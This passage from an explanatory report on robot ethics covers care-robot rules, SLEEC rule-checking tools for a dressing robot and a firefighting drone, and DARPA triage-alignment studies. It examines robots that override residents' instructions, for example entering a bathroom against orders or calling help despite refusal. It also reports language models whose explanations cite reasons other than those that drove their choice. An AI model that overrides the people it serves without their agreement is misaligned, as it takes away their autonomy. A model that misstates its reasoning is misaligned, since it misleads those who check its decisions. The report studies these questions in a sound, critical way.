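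The drawback is the needless intrusion in the second row, where Ramanayake and Nallur concede that the other two robots did better. This robot can't see through walls, so until it opens the door it can't tell a long visit from a collapse, and it can't avoid the intrusion without delaying the rescue. It goes in when a visit exceeds the average by roughly one standard deviation. If the length of visits follows a bell curve, about one in six lasts that long, and the robot would walk in on a resident almost daily. None of the three robots could knock or call through the door first, as a person would.

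### Why the adding robot was so slow

The two-hour wait comes from the particular scores and tells us little about sums in general. Going in always scores −0.7 for autonomy, because it disobeys an instruction, and 0.7 for wellbeing, which add up to 0. Staying out scores 1 for autonomy plus a wellbeing score *W* that falls as time passes:

$$W = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\,k\,(T - T_0)}} - 1$$

*T* is the time since the robot last saw the resident, *T*₀ is the average visit plus one standard deviation, or 15 minutes, and *k* controls how fast the score falls. *W* drops below 0 after 15 minutes and approaches −1 but never reaches it. The total for staying out, 1 + *W*, therefore stays above 0, and the robot goes in only when the two totals are practically equal. The score for availability is the same for both actions. If going in scored 0.8 for wellbeing instead of 0.7, the robot would enter after about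 40 minutes.

*k* grows with the number of past emergencies, which makes sense once a visit has become unusually long. But it is also proportional to the resident's health score, which is 1 in the normal case. If lower scores mean worse health, the robot's calculated concern would, oddly, grow more slowly for a frail resident than for a healthy one. Ramanayake and Nallur say they made these formulas for the simulator and that a real robot would need more accurate ones.

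### Four characters and a refused medicine

The 2024 simulation also includes a resident who refuses medicine. The robot can record the refusal, repeat the reminder or alert a care worker. Its rules include obeying the resident and alerting a care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine. Breaking the alert rule keeps the refusal private, so an exception here can protect the resident's choice, whereas the exception in the bathroom case overrode it.

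In *A Virtuous Care-Robot?*, Ramanayake and Nallur gave the robot four characters, with different preferences for autonomy and wellbeing and different willingness to take risks. They tested each character with a low-impact medicine (such as a painkiller), a medium-impact one (such as blood pressure tablets) and a high-impact one (such as insulin), after either no missed doses or two. All four characters behaved alike with the high-impact medicine, and also with the medium-impact one after two missed doses. They differed in the other three cases. This seems sensible, because the robot's character matters most when little is at stake.

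Two ethicists rated the behaviour on a scale of 1 to 5, mostly at the middle or above. One found it unacceptable to keep asking the resident to take the medicine. The other thought that the characters with a high preference for autonomy should have respected the refusal, even against the expert opinion. In a later study with care workers and older adults, trust rose more on average for rule-bending robots than for the alternative. A person controlled the robot behind the scenes, so the study measured how people react to well-chosen exceptions, not whether the software can choose them. Ramanayake and Nallur also found that cases from one kind of dilemma were of limited use for another.

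### Who should decide in a home?

Ramanayake and Nallur leave the choice of numbers, here 9 for wellbeing and 3 for autonomy, to the person or organisation with the authority to set up the robot, much as users of Principles2Plan choose the ratings. This would probably be the provider in a care home, but in a private home it could be the resident, or a daughter who pays for the robot and worries about falls.

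In *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, Draper and Sorell (2017) put such conflicts to 123 people in 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Some groups consisted of older people, others of relatives and friends who care for them, and others of paid carers. In one scenario, 75-year-old Louis falls about once a week and uses his robot to play online poker. His daughters-in-law want the robot to alert them whenever he falls and to block the poker site, but Louis refuses both.

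All three types of group looked for agreement first, but in different ways. Older people tended to suggest compromises, family carers relied on persuasion, and paid carers talked about negotiating. If that failed, the older participants mostly thought that the resident's wishes should prevail, and family carers accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers were less willing to concede. One would have told Louis that they could no longer support him at home unless he accepted the alerts. Paid carers also pointed out that they have limited time and have to share it fairly among their clients.

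Participants generally put autonomy ahead of other values, though not always ahead of safety. Draper and Sorell held this view before the study, and they coded many of the transcripts themselves, looking for six values they had already chosen. But they did not show participants this framework, and the disagreements between the groups suggest that people gave their own opinions. The study can't show how common each opinion is, and the participants were discussing imaginary residents.

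Many participants doubted that a robot could persuade people as a good carer does. They would let it press a resident only for a limited time, partly because the resident might depend on it. In another scenario, a nurse wants Marie, who has leg ulcers, to walk to the kitchen with the robot for her drinks. Some participants worried that she would become dehydrated if the robot insisted on this for too long. A robot that repeats reminders, as in the medicine simulation, needs a similar limit.

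One participant called a robot that records whether Marie has moved, and so could catch her in a lie, "very Big Brother-ish". On Hooker and Kim's account, a report to the nurse leaves Marie's autonomy intact because it interferes with none of her plans, yet people clearly mind being reported on. To account for this objection, they would have to add privacy as a separate duty, which the Andersons' list of seven doesn't include either.

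### Agreements made in advance

Some participants assumed that the resident had agreed on the robot's limits with its provider before the robot arrived, and they held the resident to that agreement. Draper and Sorell (2014) had already suggested what such an agreement might contain. It is close to Hooker and Kim's idea of informed consent, and its advantage is that Louis could decide about the alerts before a fall, when nobody is frightened or angry.

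But an agreement counts for less if the resident had little real choice. One participant thought that Marie should pay some attention to the robot because she had chosen it, but assumed that nobody had told her to accept it or go into care. Many older people may face that choice. If a resident's memory declines after the agreement, it is also unclear whether a new refusal should cancel the earlier consent. Regular reviews while the resident can still take part would help, but they would not settle what to do once the resident no longer can.

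Experts still make many of the decisions about which values count. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) drew on the research literature to compile a list of values and concerns for robots in healthcare, education and private homes, which two focus groups of technology ethics specialists then validated. A designer can use such a list as a reminder to consider privacy, but not to work out how much privacy a particular resident would give up to avoid lying on the floor for hours.

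### When the maker writes the code

Intuition Robotics has settled many of these questions for ElliQ, its companion robot for older people who live alone. ElliQ looks like a desk lamp with a touch screen beside it and uses large language models to hold conversations. Washington State's Medicaid programme began paying for it in 2026. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses the code of ethics that the company wrote for the robot.

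A family carer can suggest a goal, such as more exercise, but ElliQ promotes it only if the user agrees. Healthcare professionals whom the user connects to ElliQ set some goals themselves, including medication instructions. The code allows ElliQ to share data only with the user's explicit permission. A resident who refuses a medicine would therefore already have decided whether anyone is told, which is roughly Hooker and Kim's rule.

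ElliQ's maker keeps some decisions for itself. The robot can't access or manage financial data, even if the user asks. It also limits how often it starts a conversation each day, so that users don't come to rely on it too much. Both limits protect people who may be lonely or easy to deceive, but they also restrict users who are neither.

The code is less clear about conflicts between a user's wishes and interests. Under the code, ElliQ must always act in the user's best interest, and its unprompted recommendations should follow the user's wishes "when possible". If Marie wants to stay in her chair but her ulcers are not healing, the code doesn't specify how hard ElliQ should press her.

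Two of the seven authors work for Intuition Robotics, one as its chief executive. The paper examines the company's documents but doesn't test whether the robot's behaviour matches them. A language model has no table of duty scores like the Andersons' for an inspector to read. To find out whether ElliQ follows its code, outside testers would have to live with it for a while, refuse their medicines, ask it not to tell anyone, and check whom, if anyone, it tells.

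## Written rules with exceptions: a firefighting drone and a care robot

Intuition Robotics wrote ElliQ's code of ethics for people to read. Researchers at the University of York and their partners write a robot's rules in sentences that a lawyer or carer can read and software can check. They call these SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms the rules cover.

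A SLEEC rule has the form "when X happens, do Y, unless Z" and contains no weights. If several exceptions apply at once, the last one listed takes precedence, so whoever decides their order sets the priorities. A planner would treat such a rule as a hard constraint with built-in exceptions. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), SLEEC rules cover how a robot responds to particular conditions, not its overall goals.

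### Opening the curtains

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) explains the method using the example of a robot that helps a person get dressed at home. The robot can understand speech, open and close the curtains, and call a support team.

The rule writers, who should include users and carers as well as lawyers, ethicists and engineers, start with broad principles such as autonomy and privacy. They then look for something practical to stand for each one. Following the user's instructions can stand for autonomy, which gives the preliminary rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

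Next, they look for harm the rule could do. The user may be undressed, and people outside could see in. The writers decide that privacy matters more than autonomy here and add an exception: unless the user is undressed, in which case the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. Then they check the new version. A refusal could badly upset the user, so they add another exception: unless the user is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens the curtains. They repeat these steps until further changes no longer seem worthwhile.

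Townsend and colleagues also record the benefits and drawbacks of each exception. The exception for undressed users protects privacy but reduces autonomy and may harm the user's psychological health. The exception for distress has the opposite effects. The researchers deliberately avoid a strict priority order for the principles because the importance of each one depends on the situation.

The rule has a threshold but no weights. In a later version, the robot opens the curtains if the user's distress is above "medium". It might infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice, but someone has to decide where "medium" ends. The robot would open the curtains for a person who shouts but not for one who calmly insists.

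Whether the robot should refuse at all is also debatable, since the privacy at stake is the user's own. A carer would probably ask, "You're not dressed yet, shall I open them anyway?" and accept the answer. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman, 2025) considers settling conflicts between values through this kind of exchange between person and machine.

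### Filming a fire

*Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023) turns these sentences into a formal language with a checking tool, SLEECVAL. One of its two test cases is a drone that inspects a building after someone reports a fire. The drone sends video to human operators and can spray a little water. The video may show bystanders, which raises a privacy concern, and the drone's loud low-battery alarm could disturb people nearby.

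In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) develop the drone's rules in more detail. To protect privacy, they start with a rule that the drone sounds its alarm when the camera starts and a person is nearby. They then add a two-second limit, because a late warning is of little use to someone the drone has already filmed. If the drone can't sound the alarm in time, perhaps because the loudspeaker is broken, it returns to base.

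But the alarm is unpleasant at close range, so an alternative rule has the drone sound it when the camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case the drone returns to base, unless the temperature is above 35 °C. The last exception specifies no action, so the rule requires nothing when it applies.

| Person nearby | Above 35 °C | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound the alarm |
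| Yes | No | Return to base |
| No | Yes | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |

The order of the exceptions matters only in the bottom row. There the drone may keep filming, because Getir Yaman and colleagues treat the heat as a sign of fire and a fire as more important than a bystander's privacy. If the order were reversed, the drone would leave.

However, the drone measures air temperature, so on a hot summer afternoon it could film people without warning even if nothing was burning.

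### Sixty seconds to get home

Two sensible rules can be impossible to obey together. Under one of the drone's rules, it must not return to base for five minutes after sounding the alarm, because the operators may be standing there. Under another, it must return within one minute when its battery becomes critical and the temperature is below 25 °C, since there is then no sign of a fire that would justify draining the battery. Getir Yaman and colleagues give this sequence of events:

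| Time | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Battery becomes critical at 20 °C | Drone must return by 60 s |
| 13 s | Alarm sounds | Drone must not return before 313 s |
| 60 s | Deadline arrives | Returning breaks one rule, waiting breaks the other |

To find such cases, the tool translates each rule into a process, a formal description of which events may happen and when. It runs two processes side by side, one second at a time, and a program called FDR searches for a point where no event can happen and no more time can pass. FDR then lists the events that led to that point.

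In this sequence, the drone could have obeyed both rules by leaving during the first 13 seconds. It has no such escape if the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds at time *a* and the battery becomes critical later, at time *b*, both in seconds. The drone can't obey both rules if the ban outlasts the deadline:

$$a + 300 > b + 60, \quad\text{that is,}\quad b - a < 240$$

So in cool weather, the conflict is unavoidable whenever the battery becomes critical less than four minutes after the alarm.

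In the evaluation, the experts changed the five-minute ban so that it applies only if the battery is charged when the alarm sounds. This conflict could still arise if the battery is charged at that moment but becomes critical two minutes later, because the ban would stay in force for another three minutes.

Some conflicts depend on how the tool interprets a rule. In the 2023 drone rules, one rule requires the alarm when the battery is critical and a person is nearby, while an exception in another rule sends the drone home. In everyday English, these rules would allow the drone to do both. The tool reports a conflict because it assumes that an exception's action replaces the original one. The report is still useful because the writers then have to make clear whether they meant the exception to replace the original action or add to it.

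The tool also looks for redundant rules, which add nothing to the others. If one rule requires the robot to finish dressing the user and another requires it to finish within two minutes, the one without a time limit is redundant. Redundant rules are harmless in themselves, but they make a long list harder to review.

### What the checks found

In the 2025 evaluation, five experts in fields such as law, ethics, psychology and engineering wrote rules for both robots, and the researchers added some of their own. The figures for conflicts and redundancies are numbers of rule pairs.

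| Rule set | Rules | Conflicts | Redundancies | Rules left after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing robot, 2023 | 9 | 4 | 2 | not reported |
| Drone, 2023 | 7 | 1 | 7 | not reported |
| Dressing robot, 2025 | 21 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| Drone, 2025 | 17 | 8 | 22 | 9 |

The experts confirmed that every problem found in 2025 was real, but many had little to do with ethics. The conflicts in the dressing robot's rules arose mainly because experts had written the same rule using different names for the robot's abilities. The drone's rules had so many redundancies because the drone can do only a few things, which led the experts to write similar rules. The numbers are better evidence that people who write rules together need a checker than that they disagree about values.

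Getir Yaman and colleagues also checked models of the robots' control software against the rules. The drone's design broke one of the two rules that applied to it. When its battery was critical, a person was nearby and the temperature was high, the drone should have sounded the alarm, but it flew home without checking whether anyone was there.

The dressing robot's design broke one of five rules. Its engineers had given it one minute to complete a call for support after a fall. Another rule gives the user two minutes to agree to a second attempt after the robot abandons dressing, and the robot may not call support during that time. If the user falls and the robot then abandons dressing, it can't follow both rules. The tool can show that one of the two has to change, but it can't determine which one. An expert decided that one minute was too strict. The team could instead have made an exception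 for falls in the dressing rule, which would have got help to the user sooner.

Checking 21 rules took up to 38 minutes. Long time limits in the rules slow the tool down because it works through them second by second. When the researchers made every limit eight times longer, one check did not finish within six hours. These delays hardly matter before a robot goes into use, but they would rule out repeating the full check whenever a user changes a preference.

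### Looking for gaps

Checking rules in pairs can miss a redundancy that appears only when several rules are combined. Suppose one rule requires the robot to send a signal when the user asks for open curtains, unless the user is underdressed, and a second requires it to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. A third requires it to open the curtains within 30 minutes of the request, with the same exception. The first two rules together make the third redundant, but neither does so alone.

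Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) therefore check all the rules together in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*. Their tool can also find gaps in the rules. The rule writers describe something that must never happen, and the tool searches for a sequence of events in which it happens even though the robot obeys every rule. The rule writers can also describe something the robot must be able to do, and the tool checks whether the rules ever allow it.

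In nine projects with 233 rules, they found 62 problems, about one for every four rules. The dressing robot alone had 31 rules with 39 exceptions. None of the eight people who supplied the projects and rules had developed the tool, but all were co-authors of the paper, so outsiders might find it harder to use. The University of Toronto's *ASPEN (Autonomous Systems for Forest Protection)*, a web page about one of the nine projects, shows the rules with corrections from the check marked in blue.

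*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses a home-care robot to show why gaps in the rules matter. When the robot finds a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes. If the person does not agree, it must not call during those four minutes. An unconscious person can't agree, so the robot would leave the person who most needs help without it. The whole-set check finds this problem once someone specifies that the robot must be able to call for an unresponsive person.

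The fix is to apply the ban only if the person is responsive. The robot then needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person reacts. Calinescu and colleagues think developers should cancel the robot if they can't provide an ability that the rules require, and the researchers consider this a good outcome.

The same ban conflicts with a rule that the robot must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If a person refuses help and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later, the robot must call while the ban still applies. Calinescu and colleagues shorten the ban to one minute, which always leaves the robot time to call. But after that minute, none of the robot's three published rules stops it from calling for help against the person's wishes, even when there is no smoke. The same would be true for Louis, the man in the focus-group scenario who refused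 fall alerts.

### Where language models help

These checkers treat the names in a rule only as labels. For example, when a robot's battery is low, one rule might require it to mute notifications and another to send the user a warning. A person would see the contradiction at once, but the software misses it because it has no information that muting prevents a warning.

In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 suggest how such names are related, for example that two actions contradict each other or mean the same thing. GPT-4 identified the conflict between muting and warning. In early trials it tended to suggest relations that didn't exist, so the researchers added examples to their instructions and used a program to remove logically inconsistent suggestions. The people who wrote the rules then accept or reject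 the rest. Five people without a technical background took part in the evaluation.

This could also help with rules that a language model has drafted. A check for names with the same meaning might have caught the two overlapping rules in the gas leak example.

*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to explain conflicts by putting FDR's lists of events into plain language. The lists are hard for a lawyer to read, and eight people who tried SLEECVAL in 2023 had asked for clearer messages. In both systems, people still write the rules themselves, unlike in Principles2Plan, and they decide how to repair them.

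Other researchers are turning SLEEC rules into software that runs on the robot. In *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) connect the rules to a style of programming in which a program's behaviour changes with its circumstances. A GSSI Robotics project page uses the firefighting drone as an example.

### Consistent rules can still be wrong

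The checks compare rules with one another, with a design or with a written concern, so a bad rule can pass them all. One of Townsend and colleagues' rules has the robot close the curtains before dressing the user, unless the user is on the third floor or higher. The rule about opening the curtains has no such exception. On the third floor, the robot may therefore dress a person in front of open curtains, but if the curtains are closed and the same person, undressed, asks it to open them, it refuses. The robot can obey both rules, so there is no conflict for the software to find, but it is hard to see why the floor should matter for one rule and not the other.

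The 2025 rules for the dressing robot contain a more dangerous example. When the user falls, the robot must call support within one minute, "unless" the user does not agree to such calls, "unless" there is an emergency. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the user's agreement should matter only when there is no emergency. But the emergency exception specifies no action, and in this language an exception without an action cancels the whole rule. As printed, the rule requires a call after an ordinary fall if the user agrees, and requires nothing in an emergency. The tool confirmed that the robot's design complied with this rule.

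Adding "then call support within one minute" to the end of the rule would correct it. The whole-set check could have found the mistake only if somebody had thought to list an emergency without a call as something that must never happen. Townsend and colleagues accept that no list of exceptions is ever complete. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates SLEEC rules into standard logic, likewise calls an ethical review of the whole system "essential".

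Such a review would be easier if the tools also showed what each rule makes the robot do. The fall rule has two yes-or-no conditions, agreement and emergency, so a table like the one for the drone's camera would have four rows. A carer who read "fall, emergency: nothing required" would probably object at once. With 39 exceptions, a complete table would be far too long to read, so somebody would have to choose which cases to show.

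## Emergency triage: whom to help first

A robot can easily follow a rule to call for help when one person falls, but after an earthquake or an attack there may be dozens of casualties and far too few rescuers. Triage is the quick assessment that determines who gets medical care first. According to DARPA, the US military's research agency, a handful of medics typically do it in chaotic, dangerous conditions.

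A rescue robot's planner could follow several priorities. It could save as many lives as possible, help the worst-off first, or go to the nearest casualty, which requires no medical knowledge. It could draw lots, so that everyone has an equal chance of being helped first. It could also put the rescuers' safety above everything else, since an injured rescuer can't help anyone and becomes one more casualty.

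### Two casualties and one robot

The figures in this example are invented. A robot that can stop bleeding enters a damaged building where there are two casualties. It needs three minutes to treat each casualty and three minutes to move between them.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time from the entrance | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Chance of survival if treated now | 90% | 50% |
| Loss for each minute of waiting | 2 points | 3 points |

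If the robot goes to Ana first, it reaches her after 2 minutes and Ben after 8, so their chances of survival are 86% and 26%. If it goes to Ben first, it reaches him after 4 minutes and Ana after 10, so his chance is 38% and hers is 70%. Starting with Ana saves 1.12 lives on average, and starting with Ben saves 1.08. A planner that saves the most lives therefore starts with Ana, while one that helps the worst-off starts with Ben. Across a hundred such incidents, starting with Ben would save about four fewer people.

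Ben's low chance of survival has no influence on which order saves more lives. Only the cost of waiting does. Starting with Ana makes Ben wait 4 minutes longer, and starting with Ben makes Ana wait 8 minutes longer. If Ben loses *d* points per minute, Ana should come first when

$$8 \times 2 > 4 \times d$$

so the threshold for *d* is 4. A badly hurt person whose condition is stable can wait, and a less badly hurt person who is getting worse quickly can't.

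The robot also has to estimate *d*, which is difficult. In Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions*, a speaker explains that medics often roll a casualty over to check the back for blood, which the robots don't do. If Ben had a hidden wound and was losing 5 points per minute, the robot should go to him first. If it missed the wound, it would still start with Ana, so a wrong assessment can change the order as much as a different priority would.

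Protecting rescuers can also change who gets help first, depending on whom the officer in charge sends. If the ceiling above Ben may collapse, the officer might keep the medics out until someone has propped it up, but send the robot in at once.

### Matching software to a medic

Experienced medics could disagree about Ana and Ben. Researchers in DARPA's *In the Moment* programme measure how a particular person makes difficult decisions, set software to decide in the same way, and test whether people are then more willing to hand decisions over to it. They don't try to settle the disagreements themselves. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, calls the people whose decisions the software is meant to match "trusted humans". DARPA (2025) told applicants for related funding that it was interested in decisions on which experts often disagree, not in training AI for tasks with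 a clear right answer.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, describes how a person makes decisions using scores on four attributes. Merit focus is how much a medic considers patients' moral responsibility for what happened, and affiliation focus is how much the medic favours people connected to his or her own unit. The other two are concern for personal safety and a tendency to search for more casualties instead of staying with the current one.

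The software company Kitware built some of the decision software. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and the software then picks the option whose ratings are closest to the target scores.

Suppose an attacker and a victim have comparable injuries. Treating the victim first scores 0.9 on merit focus, treating the attacker first scores 0.1, and the medic's own score is 0.3. The software puts the attacker first, because 0.1 is closer to 0.3 than 0.9 is. But if the medic's 0.3 means that he favours the victim in three out of ten such cases, software that handled each case separately would favour the attacker in all ten instead of seven.

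Personal safety is a strange attribute to copy into a robot, because staying back from a burning vehicle protects a medic's life but would protect only equipment if a robot did it.

### Sixty-two dilemmas

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested an early version of the idea on 62 written triage scenarios. They used six attributes: sticking to protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing to care for current patients, moral desert (favouring patients who have behaved well) and utilitarianism (doing the most good overall). Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled each answer as high or low on an attribute. The researchers described a label, such as high fairness, to language models and counted how often the models picked the answer with that label.

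They also tried a form of voting. The model answers five times with the instruction for the target and five times with the opposite instruction, and the second set counts as votes against. For example, if three of five "high fairness" answers choose option A and two choose B, but all five "low fairness" answers choose A, then A scores 3 − 5 = −2 and B scores 2 − 0 = 2, so B wins. The subtraction removes the model's general tendency to choose A, which is unrelated to fairness.

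These are the percentages of matching answers, averaged over high and low targets:

| Model | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 50 | 48 | 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50 | 62 | 75 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 69 | 83 |
| Llama 2 13B | 50 | 78 | 85 |

The first column is 50 by design, because a model that gets no instruction can't adapt to the target, so its answer matches either "high" or "low" and misses the other. Compared with that, 85% is a clear success, though Falcon didn't benefit at all.

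The target in this study was a high or low level of one attribute, not a real medic. Hu and colleagues also designed the labels to be obvious to people, so the test measures whether a model can follow a description. Some attributes had very few scenarios, with only three for protocol. This may be why the paper's main text lists utilitarianism and risk aversion as the hardest attributes to match, while the appendix lists fairness.

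One scenario shows how hard it is to infer a person's values from a choice. Six wounded soldiers arrive at a field hospital, where the medic has an inexperienced assistant. The medic can treat three alone and leave three to the assistant, which gives the medic's patients a high chance of survival and the assistant's a low one. Or they can treat all six together, which gives everyone a moderate chance. Hu and colleagues label the first option high risk aversion.

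The label makes sense numerically. If the first option gives three patients a 90% chance of survival and the other three a 10% chance, while the second gives all six a 50% chance, three survive on average either way. But the probability that fewer than two survive is about 2% with the first option and 11% with the second. A medic might still choose the second because everyone's chances are equal. That medic would be labelled a risk-taker, and software matched to that score could then take risks in cases where equality isn't at stake.

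The models' explanations can also mislead. In another scenario, an ambulance crew has loaded an armed robber when it learns that the clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. The ambulance has room for only one patient. Llama 2 13B, instructed to value continuing care, kept the robber on board. Its explanation cited continuity of care but added that nobody should judge a patient's worthiness, which is an argument about fairness. A medic who read this might expect the software to ignore blame in other cases too, although nobody had instructed it to.

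In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) ran newer models on the same scenarios. In their main example, a car has injured a thief and, less seriously, a person who tried to stop the thief. A Mistral model treated the thief first when given no instruction, but when told to value moral desert, it treated the other person first, on the same medical facts, because of that person's greater "moral merit".

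A larger model didn't always give a closer match. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 74.1%, slightly below the 75.0% of a Mistral model a tenth its size. Kaleido, a model that rates how relevant a value is to a choice, did best with 82.6%, but it got only 50% on fairness, no better than chance. Much stronger models exist now and would probably follow the instructions more reliably, but they would not solve the problem of the field hospital, where different values can lead to the same choice.

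### Would medics hand over the decision?

McVay and colleagues then tested the idea with real medics. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. After answering questions that measured their attributes, the participants saw decisions from software matched to them, unmatched baseline software and software set to a very different profile. They rated how much they trusted each one.

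When participants had to choose between the matched and the baseline software, they delegated to the matched one 85% of the time. The correlation between similarity and trust was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. These results are compatible because participants couldn't keep the decision themselves, and a medic who has to pick one of two programs can prefer the more familiar style without trusting either much.

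The 85% target is therefore easy to misread. Kitware says the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, aims to raise the preference for matched over baseline software from 60% to 85%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) instead describes the target as the share of human decisions delegated to AI. Preferring matched software is very different from delegating decisions to AI, and the medics' result is evidence only of the preference.

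McVay and colleagues report that the attribute scores also predicted how people behaved in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients. The attributes therefore seem to reflect how people act as well as how they answer a questionnaire.

People without medical training responded in a similar way. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians. When the software made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. Explanations helped most when the software agreed with the participant, which is a little worrying because an explanation is most useful when it makes someone reconsider.

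British researchers ran trials with military medics in October 2025, using DARPA's methods. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, participants reviewed the responses of a "medic", decided whether they would delegate to it, and only afterwards learned that it was AI. This design isolates the effect of shared priorities, but it doesn't test whether medics would delegate to something they know is a machine. Dstl has published no figures from the trials so far.

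More delegation is not necessarily better, either. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that people already trust AI too much in grave decisions and that AI should sometimes counteract this. Matching software's priorities to a medic's could make the problem worse. If the software misses a wound, its choice will still look like one the medic would have made, so the medic has less reason to check it.

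### What rescue workers want, and what robots decide

Research with rescue workers has mostly asked what matters to the people who will work beside the robots. Harbers, de Greeff and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue*, used value assessment workshops to identify important values and the tensions between them. They thought the ethics of rescue robots had received less attention than the ethics of military and healthcare robots. *Empirical Investigation of Values Affected by AI Systems for Fire Services* (2024) continued this work through focus groups with fire service personnel. It considers AI as a way to help firefighters understand the situation better and make decisions.

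*First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (2025), a survey of first responders and robot operators, notes that developers don't always consult firefighters early on, and that heat, radiation, rough terrain and unreliable communications still limit what robots can do. Unreliable communications also create an ethical problem. If the connection fails after the robot has found two casualties, no operator can choose whom to help first, so the robot needs a priority set beforehand.

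The DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition for robots and drones, shows fairly clearly how developers currently divide the work between machines and medics. One team, Chiron from Carnegie Mellon University, sends drones and four-legged robots into dangerous areas ahead of the medics, who still give the treatment. eWeek's *Inside DARPA's High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots* quotes team member Elenberg, who wants the machines to show where people are, who is most at risk and how responders can reach them.

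In 2025, teams earned points for correctly identifying injuries and lost points for wrong submissions, according to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, so they were not competing over whom to treat first. The top-scoring team, DART, got 536 points in one run and 192 in the other, which suggests that performance still depended heavily on the conditions. For the final, scheduled for November 2026, DARPA added an exercise that scores how well the machines work with medics.

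*Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes a system for the challenge and likewise presents it as a tool for expert responders, not a replacement for their judgement. Such a system can still influence the order of treatment, because a medic who gets a list of twenty casualties sorted by urgency will probably start at the top.

### Who should set the order?

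One advantage of a medical protocol is that it treats strangers alike. The widely used START protocol sorts casualties into a few groups by quick checks, such as whether they can walk and how they are breathing. Experts can debate a protocol in advance and test it on past disasters, and bereaved families can find out afterwards whether the medics followed it. Medics also don't have to decide alone whose life matters more. But a protocol with only a few groups can put two casualties in the same one without settling whom to help first.

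The commander on the scene may know that a second building is about to collapse or that three more ambulances are five minutes away. This information can reverse the order in which people should be helped, but it isn't in a protocol, and a medic treating a patient doesn't have it. The commander is also responsible for the whole operation. However, as in the gas leak example, a person can adjust only a few settings during an emergency, so most of the priorities have to be decided before the alarm.

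*In the Moment* is based on the argument for following an individual expert's judgment. *From Talk to Triage* rejects a single set of universal values and argues for AI that people can adapt to the user, the task and the context. Smith and colleagues add that some decisions must be made in seconds, too fast for human oversight, and that software acting alone should then decide as a trusted person would. A medic who has to defend a decision afterwards can also do so more honestly if he or she would have made the same one. The drawback is that a casualty's chances would depend on whose profile the software happened to use, so the robot would go to Ana with one medic's settings and to Ben with another's.

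The public has a claim to decide because its members are the people who would be under the rubble. Before a disaster, nobody knows whether they will be in Ana's position or Ben's. Someone equally likely to be in either position would have a 56% chance of survival if the robot starts with Ana and 54% if it starts with Ben, which is a good reason to agree in advance on saving the most lives. Someone who cares more about the person with the worst prospects could still prefer to start with Ben, raising his chance from 26% to 38%. A public decision would at least let both views be heard, though a majority might also want to put unpopular groups last.

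These claims conflict less if each applies to a different part of the decision. Medics may not decide for themselves whether a patient's guilt or military unit counts, because the First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which they treat wounded soldiers. Software that copied a medic's preference for his own unit could break that rule by passing over an enemy soldier with more urgent injuries. But good medics can disagree about whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current one, and neither choice implies that anyone is worth less. Matching software to an expert is much easier to defend for choices of this kind.

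## Who may set the priorities of a driverless car

There is no tested protocol for how much room a driverless car should leave a cyclist, whereas medics can start from protocols that their profession has tested on past disasters. The developers of the Munich planner left the choice of its weights to a future social consensus. As bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, points out, a human driver's choices affect only the people nearby, while a whole fleet of driverless cars can follow the same program. The public, lawmakers, the car's owner or passenger, and its maker all have some claim to set these priorities.

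### Forty million answers

Everyone who uses the road bears the risk of driverless cars, including people who will never ride in one. Following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, Krügel (2024) argues in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that engineers can calculate how likely a collision is, but that this doesn't qualify them to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

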